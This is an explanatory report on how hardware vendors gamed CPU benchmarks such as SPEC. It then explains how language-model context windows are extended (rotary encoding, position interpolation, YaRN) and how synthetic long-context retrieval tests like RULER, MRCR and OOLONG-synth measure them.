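Mashey placed several vendors' optimizations for eqntott at step 5. Click thought that targeting this kind of code could be legitimate, since the same method would speed up filtering large images, but found it distasteful that compilers applied it only to code that matched eqntott very closely. This is close to step 6. Intel's faulty version fits step 7, although Mashey left open whether it was an ordinary bug or the result of excessive tuning. Mashey worked for Silicon Graphics, a competitor of Intel, but the scale does not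 depend on anyone's motives. From step 3 onward, it is based mainly on whether the change helps programs other than the benchmark, which an outsider can test.

### Choosing or shaping the benchmark

SPEC's rules apply only to companies that publish SPEC results. A company can avoid them by using another benchmark, as Apple did when it advertised its PowerPC processors as twice as fast as Intel's Pentium III. Apple based the claim on Bytemark, a collection of small test programs from Byte magazine on which its chips did unusually well, so it did not have to tamper with anything. In an editorial, Diefendorff called the claim ridiculous and the benchmark self-serving, but he gave no competing measurements. The editorial is therefore better evidence of how the trade press saw the claim than of the chips' relative speed.

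Diefendorff doubted that better benchmarks would solve the problem, because vendors had no interest in a strong independent tester. Intel, for example, expected to have the fastest chip most of the time and preferred to cover the exceptions with marketing. Diefendorff reluctantly concluded that clock speed was about as reliable as any benchmark and harder to manipulate.

In March 2004, buyers of the Pentium 4 filed a class action against Intel and Hewlett-Packard. According to *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*, a page by the buyers' law firm, Gibbs Mura, the suit alleged that Intel had secretly written benchmarks to favor the chip and paid software companies for optimizations that hid its flaws. It also alleged that Intel had tested the Pentium 4 with faster memory and disabled features of the Pentium III to make the older chip look worse. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group,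 adds that Intel allegedly released the new benchmarks as the work of an independent third party.

The tests in dispute were WebMark 2001 and SYSmark 2001, according to The Register's *FIFTEEN whole dollars on offer for cranky Pentium 4 buyers* (2014). AnandTech had used SYSmark 2001 to compare the Pentium 4 with AMD's Athlon XP. If the buyers were right, the Pentium 4's scores were inflated, which makes the Athlon XP's lead in that test more impressive.

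The two sides settled in June 2014, the day before the trial was due to start. Intel agreed to pay $15 to each eligible buyer and to donate $4 million in products or money for education. Intel and Hewlett-Packard admitted no liability and maintained that the benchmarks were fair, and no court ruled on the question.

Illinois residents could not claim under the settlement. The Illinois Supreme Court had decided a separate suit over Intel's advertising of the chip's performance, *Barbara's Sales, Inc. v. Intel Corporation* (2007). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2007) summarized the ruling as finding that the advertisements were puffery, or general praise too vague to count as deception. The only statement that the plaintiffs could show had reached every buyer was the name "Pentium 4". The settlement took ten years to win each buyer $15 and the Illinois suit failed, which suggests that consumer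 law was a weak check on performance claims.

### The 2024 Intel case

In 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors. It had found that Intel's compiler contained an optimization specifically for xalancbmk, a CPU 2017 program that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC wrote in the warning, which ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* reproduces, that the optimization relied on prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data and had "narrow applicability".

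Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites an estimate that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9%. Compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 included it. Testers ran most of the affected benchmarks in 2022, largely on Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors, so the inflated results stood for roughly one to two years before SPEC marked them.

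The three best-documented cases look similar when compared using the geometric-mean formula. In this table, the overall gain for matrix300 and the program speedups for eqntott and xalancbmk are calculated with the formula, assuming that each overall gain came from one program.

| Program | Programs in the average | Speedup of that program | Gain in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix300 (SPEC89) | 10 | more than 9 times | about 25% |
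| eqntott (SPECint92) | 6 | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 15 to 18% |
| xalancbmk (CPU 2017) | 10 | about 2.4 times | 9% |

Publishing the result for each program made matrix300 easy to spot. A program that runs 2.4 times as fast as it should is harder to notice, because legitimate scores can differ by that much between programs. On the Powerstation 550, the ordinary programs' scores had differed by a factor of more than four.

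The base rules could not prevent this kind of gaming either. They require the tester to use the same compiler and flags for every program, but a compiler can still apply a special case to one program under those flags.

### The CPU 2017 rules and how well they held

CPU 2017 was the current version when Intel's compiler produced those results. Besides the separate base result, these are the rules that did most to limit gaming:

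- Testers may not use a benchmark's names to select optimizations, and software that tunes programs as they run may not recognize a benchmark by its file name, size, checksum or symbols.
- Every optimization should produce correct code and better performance for a wider class of programs than the benchmarks, and the vendor should recommend it for that class.
- Testers must disclose enough about the hardware, software and settings for someone else to reproduce the result. They run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run.
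- Customers must be able to obtain every component within three months of publication. If the tester learns that the finished product will score more than 1.75% lower overall than the pre-production version, the tester must publish a new result.
- If any SPEC member asks for the data files behind a public claim, the tester must supply them within 10 working days.

The last rule lets competitors check one another's claims. SPEC gives the invented example of a company that advertises a score of 1,000. A rival asks for the files, learns that the machine had 50 chips, and can then point out that its own machine scored 999 with 25.

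The disclosure rule probably helped most in the Intel case. Because each result must list the compiler and its version, SPEC could attach its warning to thousands of results without repeating the tests. The ban on using names helped much less, because it stops only the crudest form of step 6 on Mashey's scale, and Intel's compiler relied on knowledge of the program's code and data.

The requirement that an optimization help other programs was the right test for the Intel case, but it was difficult to enforce. Under the CPU 2017 rules, anyone who publishes a result implicitly claims to have met it. SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest. Review by other members is voluntary for results that a company publishes itself. According to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*, SPEC's backers include Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Dell and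 other companies whose products it measures. These companies have a say in the rules, but each also has a reason to look for faults in the others' results, as Motorola did in 1996. SPEC's ruling against Intel is some evidence that a large member cannot block a penalty at will.

The disclosure requirements in the CPU 2017 rules still do not apply to results that a company shares under a non-disclosure agreement, because the rules do not count those results as public. In February 1996 a customer reported receiving scores for Sun's new workstations under such an agreement. Mashey objected that Sun could then use the figures to win sales while its competitors had no chance to examine them.

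SPEC also has fair-use rules for advertising and other public claims. A company must give the source of its figures, the date it retrieved them and the basis of any comparison, and it must label estimates. It may not compare a SPEC score with a score from a different benchmark. SPEC says that a claim to be the best among "industry-leading servers" breaks the rules because the basis is unclear. A company may claim the best score among servers with Art Deco paint, because that basis is clear and readers can decide whether the comparison is sensible.

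SPEC (2026) released a new version, CPU 2026, with 52 benchmarks in May 2026. Its rules turn the earlier implicit claim into an outright ban on "benchmark specials", optimizations fitted so closely to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably apply to independently written software. SPEC counts an optimization as a special if it detects a benchmark from SPEC-specific information, or if it depends on knowledge that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation. The second condition closely matches SPEC's finding against Intel.

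A vendor can defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up part of at least one independent, real program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of 10 runs with the optimization and the median of 10 without it. If there is evidence on both sides, or on neither, SPEC decides on less formal criteria. The defense is easy to check, because SPEC can demand the source code and repeat the runs. It is also fairly easy to meet, because a vendor that built an optimization for a benchmark can search a lot of other software for one piece of code that happens to benefit.

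## How a context window is extended

A transformer applies the same learned weights to every token, so its arithmetic works on an input of any length. Apart from memory and computing time, the main obstacle to extending its context window is the way it encodes each token's position. A developer can change that encoding with a formula and a little extra training, but getting the model to use distant text well takes much more.

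### Rotary position encoding

An attention head scores an earlier token by combining two lists of numbers, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. Most open models add information about word order through rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each list into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a token at position m, pair number j turns by

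angle = m × θ, where θ = b^(−2j/d).

Here d is the length of the list, j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a constant, 10,000 in the first Llama models. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n is then

score = sum over all pairs of A × cos((m − n)θ + φ),

where A and φ depend on the content of the two tokens. Position affects the score only through the distance m − n.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In the first Llama models, which used lists of 128 numbers and a 2,048-token window, the fastest pair makes about 326 full turns across the window, while the slowest turns about 14 degrees. At position 8,192, the slowest pair has turned 54 degrees, an angle it never reached in training.

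A rule based only on distance should carry over to longer inputs, and *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) found that it does on a task that isolates choosing a token by its position. In practice, however, models trained with rotary encoding fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this happens because the slow pairs never complete a turn in training. Each position then has its own angle, so the model can learn absolute positions.

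The failure is severe. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900. The attention score is a sum of cosines, which can stay small over the trained distances and become very large just outside them. In one example the paper plots, the score stayed between about −1 and 1 within the window and passed 8,000 beyond it.

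### Position interpolation and YaRN

Chen and colleagues' solution, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. To extend a window from L to L′ tokens, it replaces each position m with

m × L ÷ L′.

For an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the token at position 8,000 gets the angles of position 2,000. Every angle now falls within the range used in training, but neighboring tokens are only a quarter of a step apart.

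With no further training, rescaling token positions kept Llama's perplexity at 8,192 tokens below 20. After 1,000 training steps it was 6.95, better than the original model's at 2,048. Another 1,000-step run extended the window to 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues call this extra training negligible compared with the original training. Without rescaling, more than 10,000 batches of training on longer text extended the effective window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

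Position interpolation slows every pair equally, which blurs the order of nearby tokens. Peng and colleagues reported that models extended this way began to degrade beyond about eight times the original length, although the perplexity of Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was still improving at 16 times. Their own method, YaRN, leaves the fast pairs alone, since these have already passed through every angle many times in training. Let s = L′ ÷ L, and let r be the number of turns a pair makes within the original window. YaRN changes the pair's speed from θ to

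θ′ = (1 − γ) × θ ÷ s + γ × θ.

For Llama models, γ is 0 when r is below 1, so the slowest pairs get the full interpolation. γ then rises linearly to 1 at r = 32 and stays there for higher values. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (1 + 0.1 ln s)², which is about 1.6 for a sixteenfold extension.

Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 from 4K to 64K tokens in 400 training steps, or about 1.7 billion tokens. Another 200 steps produced a 128K version, still trained on 64K segments. They evaluated it partly by how well it predicted long texts. This is weak evidence that a model uses its whole window, because nearby text is enough to predict most words.

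A developer can extend a window without further training. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended a Qwen3 model's window from 256K to one million tokens and tested it on the 13 synthetic tasks of the RULER benchmark. The method keeps exact positions for the nearest tokens, typically about 2,000, and gives each group of more distant tokens a shared position. The groups are only as large as the input requires, which is four tokens for an input of one million.

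| Method | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

YaRN more than doubled the score at one million tokens but lowered it by 12.5 points at 256K, because it applied the same rescaling to shorter inputs. A deployer who uses YaRN to handle an occasional very long document may therefore get worse answers on all the shorter ones. Jet-Long avoided the loss at 256K, but its score still fell by more than 10 points between 256K and one million tokens.

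### Long distances are rare in training

Rescaling makes the angles familiar, but a model must also be trained to connect distant tokens. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that models get little of this training. A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens that are i positions apart, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbors and only one pair at the maximum distance. Even if every document filled the window, only a quarter of all pairs would be at least half a window apart. In SlimPajama, a widely used training set with many shorter documents, the share was below 20%, and less than 5% of pairs were at least three quarters of a window apart.

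An and colleagues tested whether a model's effective length depends on how often tokens that far apart occur in its training. They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same data, one on 2K-token sequences and the other on 4K-token sequences, and defined effective length as the longest input in which a model could find at least two of four planted numbers. The 4K model reached an effective length of 1.4K after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2K model needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. The frequency of a distance in training therefore seems to matter more than the nominal training length.

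They also changed how trained models encode position, without retraining them. Their method, STRING, drops the largest third of the distances between tokens and reuses smaller ones, which were more common in training, for tokens that are far apart. At 128K tokens, the RULER score of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7, and that of Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6. The weights had not changed, so poorly learned positions must have been limiting these models. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained only three points. On InfiniteBench, which has nine more varied tasks, Llama 3.1 70B gained 11.6 points on average, but about 8 of those came from a single task, looking up a value by its key. Rare distances seem to explain failed lookups better than they explain other failures.

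The obvious remedy is to train on more long text, but that is expensive, and labeling examples of long tasks takes people a lot of work, so developers often generate synthetic examples. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, extended Llama 3 8B from 8K to 32K by changing the constant b, then fine-tuned copies on real or synthetic examples. On a test of finding an answer among many passages, scored from 0 to 1, the model got 0.45 without fine-tuning, 0.49 with the best synthetic data and 0.83 with real data. On a test of citing the right documents, the synthetic data did almost as well as the real data, at 0.79 against 0.81. All the fine-tuned copies had the same window, so the differences between them came from their fine-tuning data.

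### Attention spreads over more tokens

The other pressure comes from the attention weights, which always sum to one. Suppose that one relevant token scores a points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all have equal scores. Its share of the weight is

e^a ÷ (e^a + n − 1).

With an advantage of 10, e^a is about 22,000. Among 10,000 tokens, the relevant token gets 22,000 ÷ 32,000, or about 69%, of the weight. Among a million tokens, it gets about 2%.

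A trained model can offset this effect by producing larger score differences, which sharpen its attention. An advantage of 14.6 instead of 10 would restore the 69% share at a million tokens. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase. YaRN's multiplier does some of this sharpening automatically. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026), the multiplier grows roughly as the square of the logarithm, which is more than this simple case requires.

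Real text is harder because the other tokens' scores are not all equal. A longer document is likely to contain more passages that resemble the relevant one, and multiplying every score also increases the lead of any distractor that already scores higher than the relevant passage.

Rotary encoding can cause such errors by itself. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) calculates that, with the constant used in Llama 3, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens. The fast pairs help a head tell adjacent positions apart, but they also make scores fluctuate with distance, sometimes enough to reverse which of two tokens scores higher. The slow pairs are steadier but barely distinguish neighbors. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a given comparison in one head will have at least one of these problems beyond some length. This does not set a limit for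 a whole model, which has many heads that can specialize. Adjusting the fast pairs without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama 3.1 8B, though these were the best results among many settings.

### Llama 4 Scout

Meta pre-trained and post-trained Llama 4 Scout with a 256K context, according to *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), so the advertised ten-million-token window is about 39 times as long. Between the two stages, Meta also trained the model on specialized long-context data, but the announcement does not give their sequence length.

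To reach ten million tokens, Meta relied on Scout to generalize beyond the lengths it was trained on. It placed layers with no position encoding among the rotary ones, so that part of the model is not exposed to unfamiliar rotation angles, and it sharpened attention when running the model. As evidence, Meta cited tests of how well the model retrieved a planted item from long text and how well it predicted successive tokens across ten million tokens of code. A model can pass the first test by finding one conspicuous item and do well on the second largely by using nearby code, so neither shows that Scout can combine facts from distant parts of a ten-million-token input.

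Outsiders were cautious about the figure from the day of release, when Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, called it a "claimed" length. Checking it at full length would take a lot of memory. The invented 60-layer model described earlier would need about 2.5 terabytes for a single sequence of ten million tokens. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* catalogue page nevertheless gives the context length simply as 10M.

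SmolLM3, a smaller open model, provides some indirect outside evidence on the design because it also mixes rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, tested a version trained on 4K sequences. The model found a planted item every time at 4K and never at 8K. Mixing the layers is evidently not enough to extend the context window, although Scout also had sharpened attention and extra long-context training.

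### Training models to generalize to longer inputs

Vasylenko and colleagues argue that models overfit to their training length, or adapt too closely to it. In their experiments, small transformers improved on longer inputs early in training and then got worse. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a model's internal numbers to zero during training, reduced the problem when applied at the right point in each layer. They trained SmolLM3 on another billion tokens, still in 4K sequences, with a modified form of dropout. They also limited its rotary layers to the nearest 4K tokens, which did not help without dropout.

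| Input length | Finding one planted item | RULER average |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 100 | 77.8 |
| 8K | 100 | 54.3 |
| 16K | 100 | 44.1 |
| 32K | 100 | 27.4 |
| 256K | 99.2 | not reported |

If effective length is the longest input at which a model keeps 85% of its 4K score, this model's is at least 256K on the first test but only 4K on RULER. The treatment also lowered the model's RULER score at 4K, which was originally 83.5. In a related experiment with 8K training, adding length-dependent sharpening of attention raised the score at 512K from 68.0 to 76.2 on a test of learning from examples. Overfitting and the spreading of attention therefore appear to be separate problems.

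Randomized YaRN trains a model on large positions without long training texts. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) assign the tokens of a short training text random positions from a much longer range, keeping them in order. An 8K-token text might have positions scattered between 1 and 24,000. The range grows during training, and the model returns to ordinary YaRN positions when in use.

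They tested the method on three benchmarks. BABILong requires combining three facts scattered through a long passage, MRCR requires finding a particular reply in a long conversation, and LongBench v2 asks four-way multiple-choice questions about real documents. They fine-tuned on texts of up to 8K tokens for the first two and up to 32K for the third. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on longer inputs.

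| Method | BABILong, 128K | MRCR, 64K–128K | LongBench v2, 32K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.7 | 5.6 | 33.6 |
| YaRN only when in use | 21.3 | 11.4 | 34.3 |
| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 67.2 | 44.1 | 39.7 |
| Randomized YaRN | 83.9 | 68.8 | 41.2 |

YaRN extended the range of positions the model could handle, but turning it on without fine-tuning made little difference. Most of the improvement on BABILong came from training on the task itself, since fine-tuning also raised scores on short inputs from about 23 to above 90. The fairest comparison for the new method is ordinary fine-tuning with YaRN, which it beat by 17 points on BABILong and 25 on MRCR. On a test with real documents, where guessing would score 25, its lead was only 1.5 points for this model and 4.4 for another, Olmo3-7B.

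## Synthetic retrieval tests

Many of the scores for context-extension methods come from synthetic retrieval tests such as RULER and MRCR. In these tests, a program plants artificial items in a long filler text, asks the model about them, and compares the answer with what it planted. Researchers have made the tests harder several times since 2023, because the best models kept reaching near-perfect scores. Some newer versions require the model not only to find items but also to trace links or count them.

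### Needle in a haystack

Gregory Kamradt published the best-known version, needle in a haystack, in 2023. The haystack is a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The needle is an unrelated sentence that recommends eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park on a sunny day. The tester follows these steps:

1. Cut the essays to a chosen length, such as 100,000 tokens.
2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, such as 30% of the way through.
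3. Send the whole text to the model and ask for the best thing to do in San Francisco.
4. Check whether the answer mentions the sandwich and the park.
5. Repeat with other lengths and depths.

The results form a grid that shows where in the window the model misses the needle.

Anthropic advertised Claude 2.1 with a 200,000-token window, but the model did badly on this test in 2023. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (2023) reports that Anthropic raised the score from 27% to 98% by starting the model's answer with words that introduced the most relevant sentence in the context. Anthropic attributed the lower score to the model's reluctance to base an answer on a single sentence that looked out of place.

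If that is right, the first score greatly understated how well the model could find text. But the second score came from a prompt suited to questions with a one-sentence answer, and that prompt would be little use to a lawyer who wanted every clause about termination. Both scores came from the same model with the same window, so a retrieval score means little without the prompt that produced it.

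By 2024 most models passed the single-needle test. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, remarked that leading models' near-perfect scores on such tests left little to learn. They made the search harder by replacing the essays with pairs of random 32-character codes, so that the target looked just like the rest of the text. The model received the first code of one pair and had to return the second. For most of the 17 models they tested, accuracy fell as the text got longer, usually most sharply toward the middle of the text, though GPT-4o and Jamba 1.5 Large had perfect scores throughout.

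### RULER

Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia designed RULER to test more than whether a model can find one conspicuous sentence. Its 13 tasks fall into four groups, shown here with invented examples.

| Group | Tasks | Sample item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle retrieval | 8 | "The magic number for harbor is 4817265." What is the magic number for harbor? | 4817265 |
| Variable tracking | 1 | X1 = 58213, and far apart in the text, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2. Which variables have the value 58213? | X1, X2, X3 |
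| Word counting | 2 | A long list in which "maple", "river" and "candle" appear more often than any other word. Which three words are most common? | maple, river, candle |
| Question answering | 2 | A paragraph about a bridge among hundreds of unrelated paragraphs. When did the bridge open? | 1932 |

The needle tasks vary in what the needle contains, how many other needles serve as distractors, and how many items the model must return. In the hardest setting, the whole haystack consists of needles with other keys.

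Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length. They averaged the scores on the 13 tasks at each length. They set the threshold for effective length at 85.6, the score at 4K tokens of Llama 2 7B, a small model with a 4K window.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
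| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | more than 128K | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 66.6 |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 83.1 |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1M | 16K | 95.1 | 72.1 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | less than 4K | 82.3 | 65.0 |

The advertised context window was at least 32K tokens for all 17 models, but only ten scored above the threshold at that length. Sixteen had an effective length below the advertised one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, but the test stopped at 128K, about an eighth of its advertised window.

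The gap between claimed and effective length was often too large to depend on the exact threshold, but some models scored close to it. GradientAI's model missed the threshold at 32K by 0.2 points, and a threshold of 84 would have doubled the effective length of four of the 17 models. A threshold relative to each model's 4K score would have favored LWM 7B, which failed at every length but kept 79% of its 4K score at 128K, compared with 69% for Llama 3.1 70B.

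The ranking also depended on which input lengths counted most. Qwen2 72B came fourth when Hsieh and colleagues gave more weight to short inputs and ninth when they gave more weight to long ones.

The researchers also tested Yi 34B on inputs of up to 256K tokens to see how it failed. It retrieved ordinary numbers almost perfectly but sometimes returned only part of a 32-digit code. When the haystack consisted entirely of other needles, its score fell by about 40 points at 256K, and it often returned a value from near the right place. When it had to return several values for one key, it often repeated some and left out others.

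The prompt for one of the word-counting tasks included a worked example. At 128K, Yi copied more than 80% of its output from that example, which it did not do on short inputs. Removing the example did not help, because the model then copied the beginning of the text. Mistral 7B sometimes answered with common English words, such as "the" and "an", without counting the words in the list.

Like Anthropic with Claude 2.1, Hsieh and colleagues supplied the opening words of each answer, in their case to prevent refusals and explanations. They did only preliminary work on how much prompt wording mattered, so it may account for some of the differences between models.

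### MRCR and GraphWalks

Even after models could reliably find a single needle, they still had difficulty with tests that require several connected steps. In Roberts and colleagues' "threading" task, the text contains pairs of codes, and the second code of one pair is the first code of another. Given the first code in a chain, the model must follow up to 25 links and return the final code. Accuracy was much lower than for single lookups, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku it fell almost to zero on the longest inputs. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when the chain ran forward through the text than when it ran backward. Following several chains at once reduced the stronger models' accuracy only slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 25 with no loss of accuracy.

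GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same idea to a network. The prompt contains a long list of links between nodes with random names, followed by an instruction. Here is a tiny invented example:

a7 → c2, a7 → f9, c2 → d4, f9 → b1, e3 → f9

For breadth-first search (BFS), the tester might ask for the nodes exactly two steps from a7, which are d4 and b1. For the other question type, Parents, the tester might ask for the nodes that link directly to f9, which are a7 and e3. In the real test, the list can fill a million tokens.

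The usual score is F1, which penalizes both missing and extra nodes:

F1 = 2 × correct nodes ÷ (nodes returned + nodes expected).

If the right answer has ten nodes and the model returns nine, eight of them correct, its F1 score is 16 ÷ 19, or 84%. BFS should be harder than Parents because a model that overlooks an early link also misses every node reachable only through it.

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. OpenAI's version presents a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing. In an eight-needle test, the user might ask for a poem about lighthouses eight times and get a different poem each time. The final instruction is to reproduce, say, the sixth poem. All eight match the description, so the model has to keep track of their order. A model that found all eight but picked one at random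 would be right one time in eight.

Recent scores on both tests show large gains within a single generation of models.

| Test and input length | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, eight needles, 256K–512K | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5 | GPT-6 Astra: 100 |
| MRCR v2, eight needles, 512K–1M | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8 | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256K | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 |
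| GraphWalks BFS, 1M | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 |

OpenAI published the MRCR scores when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing." That is a fair description of this particular challenge, since the shortfall from a perfect score in the longest range dropped from 26.2 points to 3.7.

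OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get a lower score. The 512K–1M range also extends past Astra's maximum input, so its longest items may be longer than anything a customer can send. In the public version of MRCR, the score measures how closely the returned text matches the correct text, so 96.3 is an average similarity and not exactly the percentage of correct answers.

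The GraphWalks scores come from Agentpedia, a secondary site that attributes them to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A second site, jc-aiwiki, lists the same BFS scores at one million tokens and reports that Mythos 5 ran at maximum effort, with results averaged over five trials. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on Parents questions at one million tokens, so its remaining difficulty was following links over several steps rather than reading a list that long.

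Comparing the two companies' models is harder. OpenAI's announcement leaves the MRCR entries for Claude and Gemini blank and reports no GraphWalks scores, although OpenAI created that test. Anthropic stopped featuring GraphWalks soon after the Mythos 5 release. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists only one long-context test, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. The September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists only ProgramBench.

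Anthropic values ProgramBench because some runs use the full million-token window and the tasks "closely align with practical downstream use cases." But a ProgramBench score combines long-context ability with programming skill. The change also means readers can no longer follow progress on BFS at one million tokens, where Mythos 5 still had about 20 points to gain.

Differences between tokenizers further complicate comparisons. Roberts and colleagues found that a pair of random codes took about 50 tokens in GPT-4o and 75 in Gemini 1.5, so two tests of the same nominal length may contain different amounts of text.

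### OOLONG-synth

In the tests above, most of the text is irrelevant once the model has found the right items. OOLONG-synth requires the model to use much or all of the text. It takes examples from ten existing classification datasets, such as short texts that people had sorted by topic or type, and joins many of them into one long document.

An invented document might contain thousands of lines like "May 3, user 417: How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" The model might have to count the lines where a user wants a number. Other tasks cover only certain users or periods, such as checking whether user 417 asked for numbers more often than for names. The document does not label lines by the type of answer requested, so the model must classify each relevant line and add up the results.

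Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, ran GPT-5.4 on both RULER and OOLONG-synth, giving it the full document in one call.

| Document length | RULER | OOLONG-synth | Random guessing on OOLONG-synth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 95.4 | 71.8 | 22.6 |
| 20K | 93.8 | 66.6 | 22.5 |
| 40K | 95.4 | 60.0 | 18.4 |
| 80K | 95.4 | 53.9 | 18.1 |
| 160K | 92.9 | 55.6 | 19.1 |
| 320K | 95.4 | 47.9 | 16.1 |

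At the 85.6 threshold, GPT-5.4 has an effective length of at least 320K on RULER, but it scores below the threshold at 10K on OOLONG-synth. Part of the difficulty is unrelated to length, since the model lost 28 points even on the shortest documents. It lost another 24 points on longer documents, which also contain more lines to classify.

The samples were small, with 65 questions per length for RULER and 30 for OOLONG-synth. Each OOLONG-synth score has a standard error of up to about nine points if every answer is scored as right or wrong. The difference between any two neighboring lengths could therefore be due to chance, but the overall decline is less likely to be, because the scores fell at four of the five steps.

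Sandlund's main experiment suggests that a large window may not be the best way to handle this kind of task. He fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to divide a document among copies of itself, each of which could hold at most 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG-synth it scored 56.1 at 80K and 47.0 at 320K, about the same as GPT-5.4 with a million-token window. At 160K it did worse, scoring 46.4 to GPT-5.4's 55.6.

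The same model shows how RULER's average can hide failures on individual tasks. At 320K it found every needle but scored only 64 on variable tracking and 18 on a word-counting task that requires finding the most common words in a list. Its average was still 85.8 because eight of the 13 tasks are needle retrieval. That is just above RULER's threshold, so the model's effective length by this measure would be at least 320K.

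Leading models have saturated the single-needle test and RULER. GPT-6 Astra has also saturated eight-needle MRCR up to 512K tokens and has little room to improve up to one million. Published scores on GraphWalks BFS at one million tokens and on OOLONG-synth show that these tests can still distinguish between models. They may distinguish less well between newer models, since GPT-5.4 was well behind OpenAI's best model by the time Sandlund published the OOLONG-synth results in October 2026.

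### Finding every fact

A score close to 100 can still be too low for work that requires a complete answer. Suppose a company wants the renewal dates of 40 leases, all in one long input, and the model has a 98% chance of finding each date. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 40 is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

The model finds 39.2 of the 40 dates on average, but its list is incomplete more than half the time. This table gives the chance of a complete list for other numbers of facts and other levels of recall (the share of relevant facts that the model finds).

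| Recall per fact | 10 facts | 40 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To have a 95% chance of finding all 40 facts, the model would need to find each one about 99.87% of the time. A test with a few hundred items cannot reliably distinguish that rate from 99%.

The estimated chance of a complete list depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. If the model finds every fact in 98% of runs and none in the other 2%, its average recall is 98%, and so is its chance of a complete list. If it never misses more than one fact per run, it must miss one in 80% of runs to average 98%, so only 20% of its lists are complete. An average recall of 98% is therefore compatible with anything from 20% to 98% complete lists. Testers could resolve this uncertainty by reporting how often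 the model returned the full set, alongside the average.

If the model's misses were independent between runs, running it twice and combining the lists would reduce the chance of missing any given fact to 0.04% and raise the chance of a complete list to about 98%. The gain would be smaller if the model tended to miss the same facts each time, for instance because one lease described its renewal date in an unusual way.

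### What synthetic tests measure well, and what they omit

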